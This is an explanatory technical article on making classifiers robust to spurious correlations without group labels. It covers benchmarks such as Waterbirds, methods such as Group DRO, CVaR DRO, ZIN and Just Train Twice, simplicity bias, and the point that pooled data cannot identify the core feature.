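# Group-robust learning without group labels: pseudo-labelling, retraining and the link to domain generalisation

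## What is a spurious correlation, and what does it mean for a model to be robust across groups?

Training adjusts an image classifier until its answers match the labels on a set of photographs, but it doesn't separate a bird from the lake behind it. If almost every waterbird in the photographs is on water, the classifier can get most answers right from the water alone. A classifier that relies on the water will then misclassify a gull in a forest. Such a link between the label and an incidental property of the input is called a spurious correlation. A model is robust across groups if it is accurate both on the many examples where the correlation holds and on the few where it doesn't.

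The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). To control the background, they cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The 4,795 training images therefore form four groups of very unequal size, one for each combination of bird type and background.

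| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Published papers give two versions of these counts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps the two birds, listing the 3,498 as waterbirds on water. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) describes the majority the same way, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) reprints the swapped table. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the images, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56, and *SAGE* (2026) lists the same four counts as here. The swap looks like a captioning error and probably doesn't affect the accuracies in those papers, but it will confuse a reader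 who compares results group by group.

### Spurious attributes and core features

The background in Waterbirds is a spurious attribute, meaning a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be when the model is used. A waterbird appears in 85% of the 1,241 training images with a water background, but in only 1.6% of those with a land background. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set (held-out images used to compare versions of a model). Waterbirds therefore appear in 22% of the images with each background (133 of 599 for water and 133 of 600 for land), so the background carries no information about the kind of bird in this set. The bird's shape predicts the label equally well in both sets. It is a core feature, meaning one whose relation to the label stays the same across settings.

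The word "spurious" comes from statistics, where it has a causal meaning. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon, though altering the tide would not change the light. Strictly applied, this test requires researchers to establish what causes what before calling a correlation spurious, which is seldom possible for pixels. In causal inference, a confounder is the common cause of two correlated things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that in the bird example this is the bird itself, whose characteristics determine both its habitat and its label, but many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading background.

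Work on group robustness mostly sidesteps causation and asks only whether the relation holds steady. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Change is Hard*. They treat an input $x$ as made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of the label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

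The left-hand factor is the contribution of the core features, and it does not change between training and use. The middle factor is the attribute's contribution, which equals 1 when the attribute adds no further information about the label. On this account, a spurious correlation pushes the middle factor well above 1 in training while it is 1 at test time, so a model fitted to the training data is overconfident whenever the familiar background appears. The last factor, $P(y)$, is how common the label is, and it can also bias predictions. Only 23% of the training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds, so the dataset combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance.

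### Average loss and worst-group loss

A group $g = (y, a)$ is the set of all examples with label $y$ and spurious attribute value $a$. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The minority groups are those in which the attribute points to the wrong label, here landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output of model $f$ on input $x$ departs from the label $y$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples. With $n_g$ examples in group $g$, that average is a weighted sum of the groups' own average losses $L_g$:

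$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(f)$$

The worst-group loss drops the weights and keeps the largest term:

$$L_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\, L_g(f)$$

Worst-group accuracy is the matching score, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

Consider a model that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, but wrong on all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. These groups have so little weight in the average that getting every waterbird on land wrong lowers it by only 1.2 percentage points. On the balanced validation set, the same rule would be right on 600 of 1,199 images, about as good as random guessing. Sagawa and colleagues composed their test set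 the same way, so they reweight its groups to the training proportions before reporting an average.

Real networks can come close to this extreme case. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM for a single pass over the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. When trained to convergence, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but at test time it scored 97.3% on average and only 60.0% on the worst group.

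A model can classify a group perfectly in training and poorly afterwards, as a small simulation by Idrissi and colleagues shows. They gave a linear classifier one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 features of pure noise, scaled so that the spurious feature was much faster to learn than the core one. Trained with ERM, the classifier used the spurious feature to separate the majority examples and the noise to memorise each exception. New examples have different noise, so this memorisation did not help it classify the exceptions in the test set.

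We take the maximum loss over groups, rather than an average, because we don't know what mix of groups the model will meet. If the mix in use has proportions $q_g$, the expected loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average that can never exceed the largest $L_g$. A guarantee for the worst group therefore holds for every possible mix. This assumes that the proportions of the groups may change but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spells out. The guarantee doesn't cover settings that are entirely absent from the training data, which belong to domain generalisation.

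### The other standard datasets

Four more datasets recur in this literature. The counts for CivilComments come from Idrissi and colleagues, who use a simplified version with a single yes-or-no attribute, and the other counts come from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the celebrity in the photograph blond? | Gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images |
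| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with a negation, of 206,175 pairs |
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | Mention of a demographic identity | 12,731 toxic comments that mention none, of 269,038 |
| Coloured MNIST | Which handwritten digit is it? | Colour of the digit | Depends on the version |

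Papers build Coloured MNIST differently, and scores on it do not carry over from one paper to the next. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses only zeros and ones, in red and green, with green zeros as the rare group. With human group labels, the same training method has a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% in the table in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) and 10.1% in the table of Pezeshki and colleagues.

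### What group labels make possible

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the worst-group loss directly, so it requires a group label for every training example. Recomputing the maximum over the whole dataset at each step would be slow and unstable, so the algorithm keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore come to dominate training.

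Group DRO did little on its own. A large network can drive the training loss to zero on every group, which makes the average and maximum losses both zero and leaves nothing for Group DRO to correct. Trained to convergence on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Group DRO pulled ahead once Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping early or by strongly penalizing large parameters. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for Group DRO on CelebA, and 21.3% and 84.6% on Waterbirds. ERM did worse with the penalty than without it because when a model cannot fit all the training data, its errors fall first on the rare group.

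They then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

A simpler remedy is to make the groups the same size. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images out of 4,795. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. After either step the background no longer predicts the bird. Idrissi and colleagues compared both with Group DRO in 2021, and found these worst-group accuracies:

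| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO differs clearly from balancing only on MultiNLI; the other differences among the three methods that use group labels are within the noise. Subsampling also trained about seven times as fast. Idrissi and colleagues saw in their simulation that reweighting loses worst-group accuracy if training runs too long, as the model returns to memorising.

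In the ERM row, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% in their best ERM run with the same type of network. Both teams chose their final models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the difference is probably due to Idrissi and colleagues' wider search over training settings. Group DRO's advantage over ERM on this dataset is 28 points in Sagawa and colleagues' paper and under 2 in Idrissi and colleagues'. A claimed improvement over ERM therefore means little without knowing how thoroughly the researchers tuned ERM.

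Group DRO also tolerates imperfect groups, which matters for any method that has to guess them. Sagawa and colleagues reran the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM.

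### Three levels of access to group labels

Worst-group accuracies are comparable only between methods that had the same information, and Yang and colleagues distinguish three levels of it.

With group labels on both the training and validation data, a researcher can run Group DRO or balance the groups. These labels are expensive to collect. For toxic comments, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) notes that an annotator has to record every demographic identity each comment mentions. Researchers use results obtained with these labels as the reference for other methods, and Garg and colleagues still list Group DRO as a reference in 2026, at 90.7% on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues call Group DRO's performance an upper bound for methods without group labels on the training data, but the subsampling results suggest it is a strong score that other methods may match or pass.

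When only the validation data has group labels, the researcher can still measure worst-group accuracy on held-out examples and use it to choose settings such as the learning rate and stopping time. Most two-stage methods, which train a first model to expose the groups and a second to correct for them, were developed under this condition. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing these settings than for the training itself. Some methods also learn from the labelled validation examples. Jo and colleagues, for example, use them to compute the weight of every training example. This makes more use of the labels than tuning does, but results tables often list both kinds of method in the same column.

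Waterbirds also makes this level of access look better than it is. Its balanced validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, whereas a random sample of the training data of the same size would contain about 14. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier.

With no group labels on either set, methods designed for group labels have to use class labels instead. Pezeshki and colleagues found that without human group labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.5% to 67.3% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 68.4% on CelebA. Yang and colleagues consider this setting the hardest and most realistic of the three. The published scores still depend on annotation, because Pezeshki and colleagues, like everyone who reports worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks, compute it from human group labels on the test set. A team whose own data has no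 such labels can train a model by these methods but cannot check the result in the same way.

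## Why is the problem harder when the groups are not labelled?

Group labels cost money, and a team can choose the right ones to collect only if it already suspects which feature is spurious. The problem is also hard in principle, because even unlimited inputs and class labels are not enough to identify the spurious feature.

### Cues that nobody recorded

The backgrounds in Waterbirds did not have to be labelled separately, because its makers chose them. With ordinary data, somebody has to inspect each example and know what to look for. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners must be aware of a spurious correlation before they can define groups by it, even for a small validation set. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues note that many speech and translation systems have no demographic data on their users, and that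 it may be unclear in advance which groups need protection.

In medical images, the cue can be something no one thought to record. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when the markings were present. Another dataset combined photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which used different cameras. The cancer clinic's pictures also often included a ruler for tracking tumour growth. Labelling these images by age and skin tone would have missed these cues.

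*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a tool that ranks the attributes recorded with a dataset by how useful they are for predicting the label and how easily a model could detect them in the input. In one image dataset, it ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest. The ranking helps narrow down which attributes might be spurious, but it covers only recorded attributes. A high rank also does not prove that an attribute is spurious, because a genuine sign of cancer would also be useful and detectable.

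Looking at the examples a model is unsure about doesn't reliably expose the spurious cue either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a linear classifier on one core feature and one spurious feature. When the two features were strongly correlated, the classifier was confidently wrong over a large region. It was unsure mostly about examples it classified correctly.

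### Two explanations of the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show why more data cannot make up for missing group labels. The data come from two environments, meaning settings with their own distributions of inputs and labels, such as two hospitals. Each environment supplies half the examples, and nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

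In the version with handwritten digits, each image has a shape (0 or 1), a colour (red or green, also coded 0 or 1) and a label (0 or 1). In the pooled data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these data.

If shape is the core feature, shape is set by a fair coin flip, and the label is drawn to match it with probability 0.75 in both environments. Colour is then drawn to match the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. If colour is the core feature, colour is set by the coin flip, and the label is drawn to match it with probability 0.85 in both environments. Shape is then drawn to match the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

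| Process | Feature | Agreement in environment 1 | Agreement in environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is core | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is core | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is core | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is core | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under either process, once the label is known, whether shape agrees with it carries no information about whether colour does. The probability of each combination is therefore a product:

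| Combination | If shape is core | If colour is core | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape agrees | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only colour agrees | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither agrees | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The labels 0 and 1 are equally common under both processes, so the pooled distributions are identical, but the core feature is shape in one process and colour in the other. The minority groups are the 15% of examples with the wrong colour if shape is core, and the 25% with the wrong shape if colour is core. An image with the right shape and the wrong colour therefore needs protection in the first case but belongs to the majority in the second.

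The most accurate rule for the pooled data is to always follow colour, which is right in 85% of cases. This is the correct choice only if colour is the core feature, and we can't tell whether it is from the pooled data. With environment labels we can, because the core feature is the one whose agreement with the class label stays the same in both environments.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this beyond the example. Take any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments. There is always another process that generates exactly the same distribution but has different core features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. The proof rebuilds the data in a different order. With a single core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ and spurious features $x_{\text{sp}}$, the new process draws the spurious features first, then the label given those features, then the old core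 feature given both:

$$P(x_{\text{sp}})\,P(y \mid x_{\text{sp}})\,P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y, x_{\text{sp}}) = P(x_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{sp}}, y)$$

The product is the original distribution, but the label now depends directly on what used to be the spurious features. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as core, so the core and spurious features have swapped roles. The theorem allows every such process, however implausible. We know that a lake doesn't make a bird a waterbird, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

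### The mirror-image test

Lin and colleagues also trained real networks on both versions. The usual Coloured MNIST matches the process in which shape is the core feature. For the other version, they built MCOLOR, in which colour is the core feature. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

They compared ERM with two methods that try to do without environment labels. EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), guesses the environments from a first model and then looks for features that are stable across them. Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. For reference, they also tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with the true environments. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

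| Method | True environments given | Coloured MNIST, training | Coloured MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

The training accuracies support the argument. They differ between the two datasets by only 0.1 points for ERM and LfF and 1.5 for EIIL, as expected if the training data are effectively the same. A model that relies on shape will do well on Coloured MNIST and badly on MCOLOR, and a model that relies on colour will do the reverse. EIIL's 67.2% is therefore no evidence that it can identify the core feature, since it relied on shape in both cases. Only IRM switched features between the datasets, because it had the environment labels.

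### Side information that breaks the tie

Many datasets come with a record of when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues use such side information, $Z$, to infer the environments. Their method, also called ZIN, trains a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $\omega$ while a function $\rho$ sorts the examples into $K$ environments using only $Z$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\omega}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

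Here $R$ is the average loss, $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$, $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The bracket is large when $\omega_k$ has a much lower loss in its environment than the shared classifier, which happens when the extracted features relate to the label differently there. The maximisation finds the split into environments across which this relationship varies most, and the minimisation drops the features that cause the variation.

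Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that this recovers the core features if $Z$ meets two conditions, and that it fails if either is violated:

- Given the core features, $Z$ must carry no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ must change that feature's relation to the label.

The label therefore cannot serve as side information, and neither can an unrestricted choice of environment for each example. Such a choice could put all digits whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in another, making shape look as unstable as colour. EIIL assigns examples this freely, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

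The experimental results fit the conditions fairly well. One task was to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs, with gender as the spurious attribute. ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one other annotated attribute as side information, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, given gender, reached 75.0%. Another task was to classify land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other regions. ERM scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower ZIN score to climate helping to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% on this task with no side information, so its assumption sometimes holds.

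This remedy's weakness is that nobody can check its conditions without already knowing the core features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes this objection for graph data, where side information is also often unavailable. It shows that pooling can make the core and spurious parts of a graph equally predictive of the label. Two methods that infer environments then did worse than ERM.

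More recent work by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues uses poorer side information, assuming only that a recorded source, such as a camera, region or hospital, is loosely related to the environment. For example, photographs from Spain and Portugal may show the same mix of birds and backgrounds, while those from Iceland show a different mix. Their method averages a model's uncertainty over each source and requests class labels mainly from the source with the highest average. On Coloured MNIST, it reached 70% worst-group accuracy with 106 labelled examples, while equal sampling across sources needed 360. The advantage shrank as they mixed more examples from the other environment into each source. On tissue images from five hospitals, the method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst hospital, compared with 464 for equal sampling.

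Even perfect environment labels do not help if the environments are too alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a linear model that if the spurious correlation is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features. When the correlation varies, the required sample size falls with the square of the variation, provided the environments differ in enough directions. In their simulations, a sixfold increase in variation raised the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Data from a few very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also show that, under a standard type of assumption about computational hardness, there are cases where the data determine the core features but no efficient algorithm can find them.

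### Assumptions that break the tie

Without group labels or other side information, a method has to assume something about how spurious features differ from core ones. The usual assumption is that a network learns the spurious feature first, or relies on it most. EIIL, LfF and Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice (JTT) all depend on some version of this assumption. It is plausible for Waterbirds, where water is easier to recognise than the shape of a bird. MCOLOR violates it by design, because colour is both the easy feature and the core one.

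The assumption can also be doubtful on standard benchmarks. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues report that in CelebA hair colour, the core feature, is easier to learn than gender. They say this is why simple baselines came close to their method on that dataset. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* instead assumes that the relative strength of the core and spurious correlations is consistent across environments. None of these assumptions can be tested on the pooled data alone, so researchers have to justify them from knowledge of the task. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions openly, which seems the right lesson from the theorem.

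### Protecting every subset of a given size

A more cautious strategy avoids guessing which feature is spurious. It protects every subset that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, since the unknown groups must be among these subsets if none of them is smaller than that. The standard version is CVaR DRO, named after conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, it minimises

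$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1,\ \ q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

The weighted loss is largest when the examples with the highest losses get as much weight as possible, so the objective is the average loss over the worst $\alpha n$ examples. If every group has at least $\alpha n$ examples, this is never lower than the worst-group loss, because the constraint permits a weight of $1/n_g$ on each of a group's $n_g$ members, which gives that group's average loss. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses the same bound to define a notion of fairness for unknown groups.

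Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a closely related method in 2018 for fairness without demographic data. They drew on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement does the best it can for the worst-off group. They also worried that users who get poor results leave, so the next round of training data contains even fewer people like them. Their objective ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. They tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with 1,000 paid participants. In simulations based on the participants' answers, median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention rose from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse.

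The guarantee is valid but can be very loose. If a model misclassifies 5% of every group in Waterbirds, its worst-group error is 5%. But the smallest group is only 1.2% of the data, and because 5% of all examples are errors, the worst 1.2% are all errors and the worst-subset error is 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues say the bound is tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. They advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the "minority" it protects may not match any group that has suffered discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats this criticism of methods that focus on the worst-off and adds that they are highly sensitive to outliers.

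The coloured digits show where this sensitivity comes from. Suppose that shape is the core feature and $\alpha$ is 7.5%, the size of the smallest group (one label with the wrong colour). A model that uses both features has its highest losses on the 3.75% of images where neither feature agrees with the label, so half of the protected subset is noise. These images look the same in shape and colour as images where both features agree with the opposite label. The model can therefore lower its loss on the noisy images only by becoming less confident about images it gets right.

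In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) observed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. CVaR DRO and Hashimoto and colleagues' version were both less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples that ERM fitted worst, and both methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM's accuracy barely fell, but the other two methods became much worse. *Contextures* (2025) still explains the instability this way.

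Their remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch before computing the objective. On CelebA, this raised CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ERM, when models were chosen using group labels on the validation set. But mislabelled examples and merely unusual ones can both have high losses, so DORO cannot separate them by loss alone. In a separate test, discarding 0.5% worked best. That would be about 814 images across CelebA's training set, which has only 1,387 blond men, so DORO could in principle discard most of the group it is supposed to protect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) finds that many attempts to combine distributional robustness with robustness to contaminated data lack desirable properties or computational guarantees. Some fairness research has moved away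 from protecting every subset. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) instead learns to assign people to groups from their input features, with a separate classifier for each group.

### Which examples CVaR DRO picks

In the 2021 JTT paper, Liu and colleagues compared CVaR DRO with ERM and Group DRO, tuning all three on validation data with group labels. The worst-group accuracies were:

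| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.9% |

The gain over ERM was large only on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. To find out why, Liu and colleagues checked during training how many of the highest-loss examples belonged to the group where ERM does worst.

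On Waterbirds the best setting was $\alpha = 0.2$, which selects 959 images, although there are only 56 waterbirds on land. At some points in training the selected set contained as few as 20% of them, hardly more than a random sample would. On CelebA the best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, which selects 1,387 images. That is exactly the number of blond men, so a perfect selection would have contained only them. The actual selection included only 13% of them, or about 180, and the other 1,200 or so images came from groups on which ERM does better. On MultiNLI the worst group's share of the selected set fell steadily during training.

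CVaR DRO also reselects the set at every step, using the current losses. JTT selects its examples only once, from the mistakes of a first model. When Liu and colleagues refreshed JTT's selection during the final model's training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with a refresh every 50 passes over the data and 77.1% with one every 10.

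## How can a model's own mistakes stand in for group labels?

If a network learns the spurious feature before the core one, its early mistakes will fall mainly on examples where the two disagree. Finding these mistakes requires class labels but no knowledge of what the spurious feature is. Several methods therefore use them in place of group labels. These methods depend on the network learning the features in this order, which is impossible to confirm from the pooled data alone.

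These methods have two stages. The first stage trains a model that relies on the spurious attribute and turns its behaviour into pseudo-labels, which are guesses at each example's group. The second stage uses the pseudo-labels to train a final model, the only one deployed, for instance by giving more weight to examples guessed to be in a minority group.

### Just Train Twice

JTT, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, is the simplest version. Its pseudo-label records only whether the first model was right or wrong.

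1. Train a first model by ERM for $T$ passes over the training data.
2. Collect the error set $E$, the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on the new set by ERM.

The final model therefore minimises

$$J(f) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f(x),y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f(x),y)$$

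Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues choose $T$ and $\lambda$ using group labels on the validation data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that without such labels, JTT improved on ERM on only one of four datasets.

A first model trained for too long is useless, because a large network eventually memorises the exceptions and leaves the error set empty. With ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group training accuracy of 7.1% after a single pass, 35.7% with a strong penalty on large parameters, and 100% at convergence. Liu and colleagues restricted their first model with the same strong penalty and a very low learning rate, so after $T = 60$ passes it still misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The final model did well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and worse when it was much smaller or larger. On CelebA, which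 has 34 times as many images, they used a single pass.

### Why early mistakes mark the minority groups

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times, each time for one pass over the data from a different random starting point. On real images, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong. On random noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The early mistakes on real data therefore depend heavily on the examples themselves, not only on the randomness of a single training run.

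Comparing networks of different depths also shows the order of learning. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), what a shallower network could learn explained nearly all of a deep image classifier's early performance. Later training added to what the classifier had learned without undoing it.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the preference for simple features is. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their predictions, although one of these networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the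 photographs alone.

In another experiment, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of several complex features predicted it perfectly. Small networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95%. The background in Waterbirds also matches the label in 95% of the training images, so a network may rely on it even though the bird predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that, for nonlinear networks in general, how easily a network can pick up a feature may outweigh how well the feature predicts the label.

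We can estimate how much easier the background has to be from a theorem by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They study a two-layer network in which each feature is a fixed direction $v$ in the input, and a longer $v$ means a stronger signal. Early in training, the contributions of the core feature $v_c$ and the spurious feature $v_s$ to the output for class $c$ grow in proportion to

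$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number with it in the other class. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds, and water appears behind 1,057 of them and behind 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. By this formula, the network learns the water faster than the bird if the water's squared signal strength is more than 1,113/873, or 1.27, times the bird's. For landbirds and land, the threshold is only 1.07. These figures are illustrative and assume an idealised network, but they suggest that a strongly correlated spurious feature needs only slightly more signal strength to be learned first.

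Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it also learns the core feature more slowly. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) analyses a network that has already fitted a spurious feature agreeing with the label in a fraction $r$ of examples. The gradient for learning the core feature is then $4r(1-r)$ times what it would be without the correlation, which is 0.19 at $r = 0.95$. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) proves for a more general problem that gradient descent can take a long time just to find a predictor that suits the majority and ignores what is specific to the minority. JTT has to stop training its first model during this delay.

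### Learning from Failure

LfF, published a year before JTT, came out of an experiment on when a correlation in the training data does harm. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits, with digit and colour matching in 99% of the images, and tested them on images in which the two were unrelated. Networks trained to name the digit were 50.3% accurate, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. Networks trained to name the colour scored almost 100% with or without the correlation in training.

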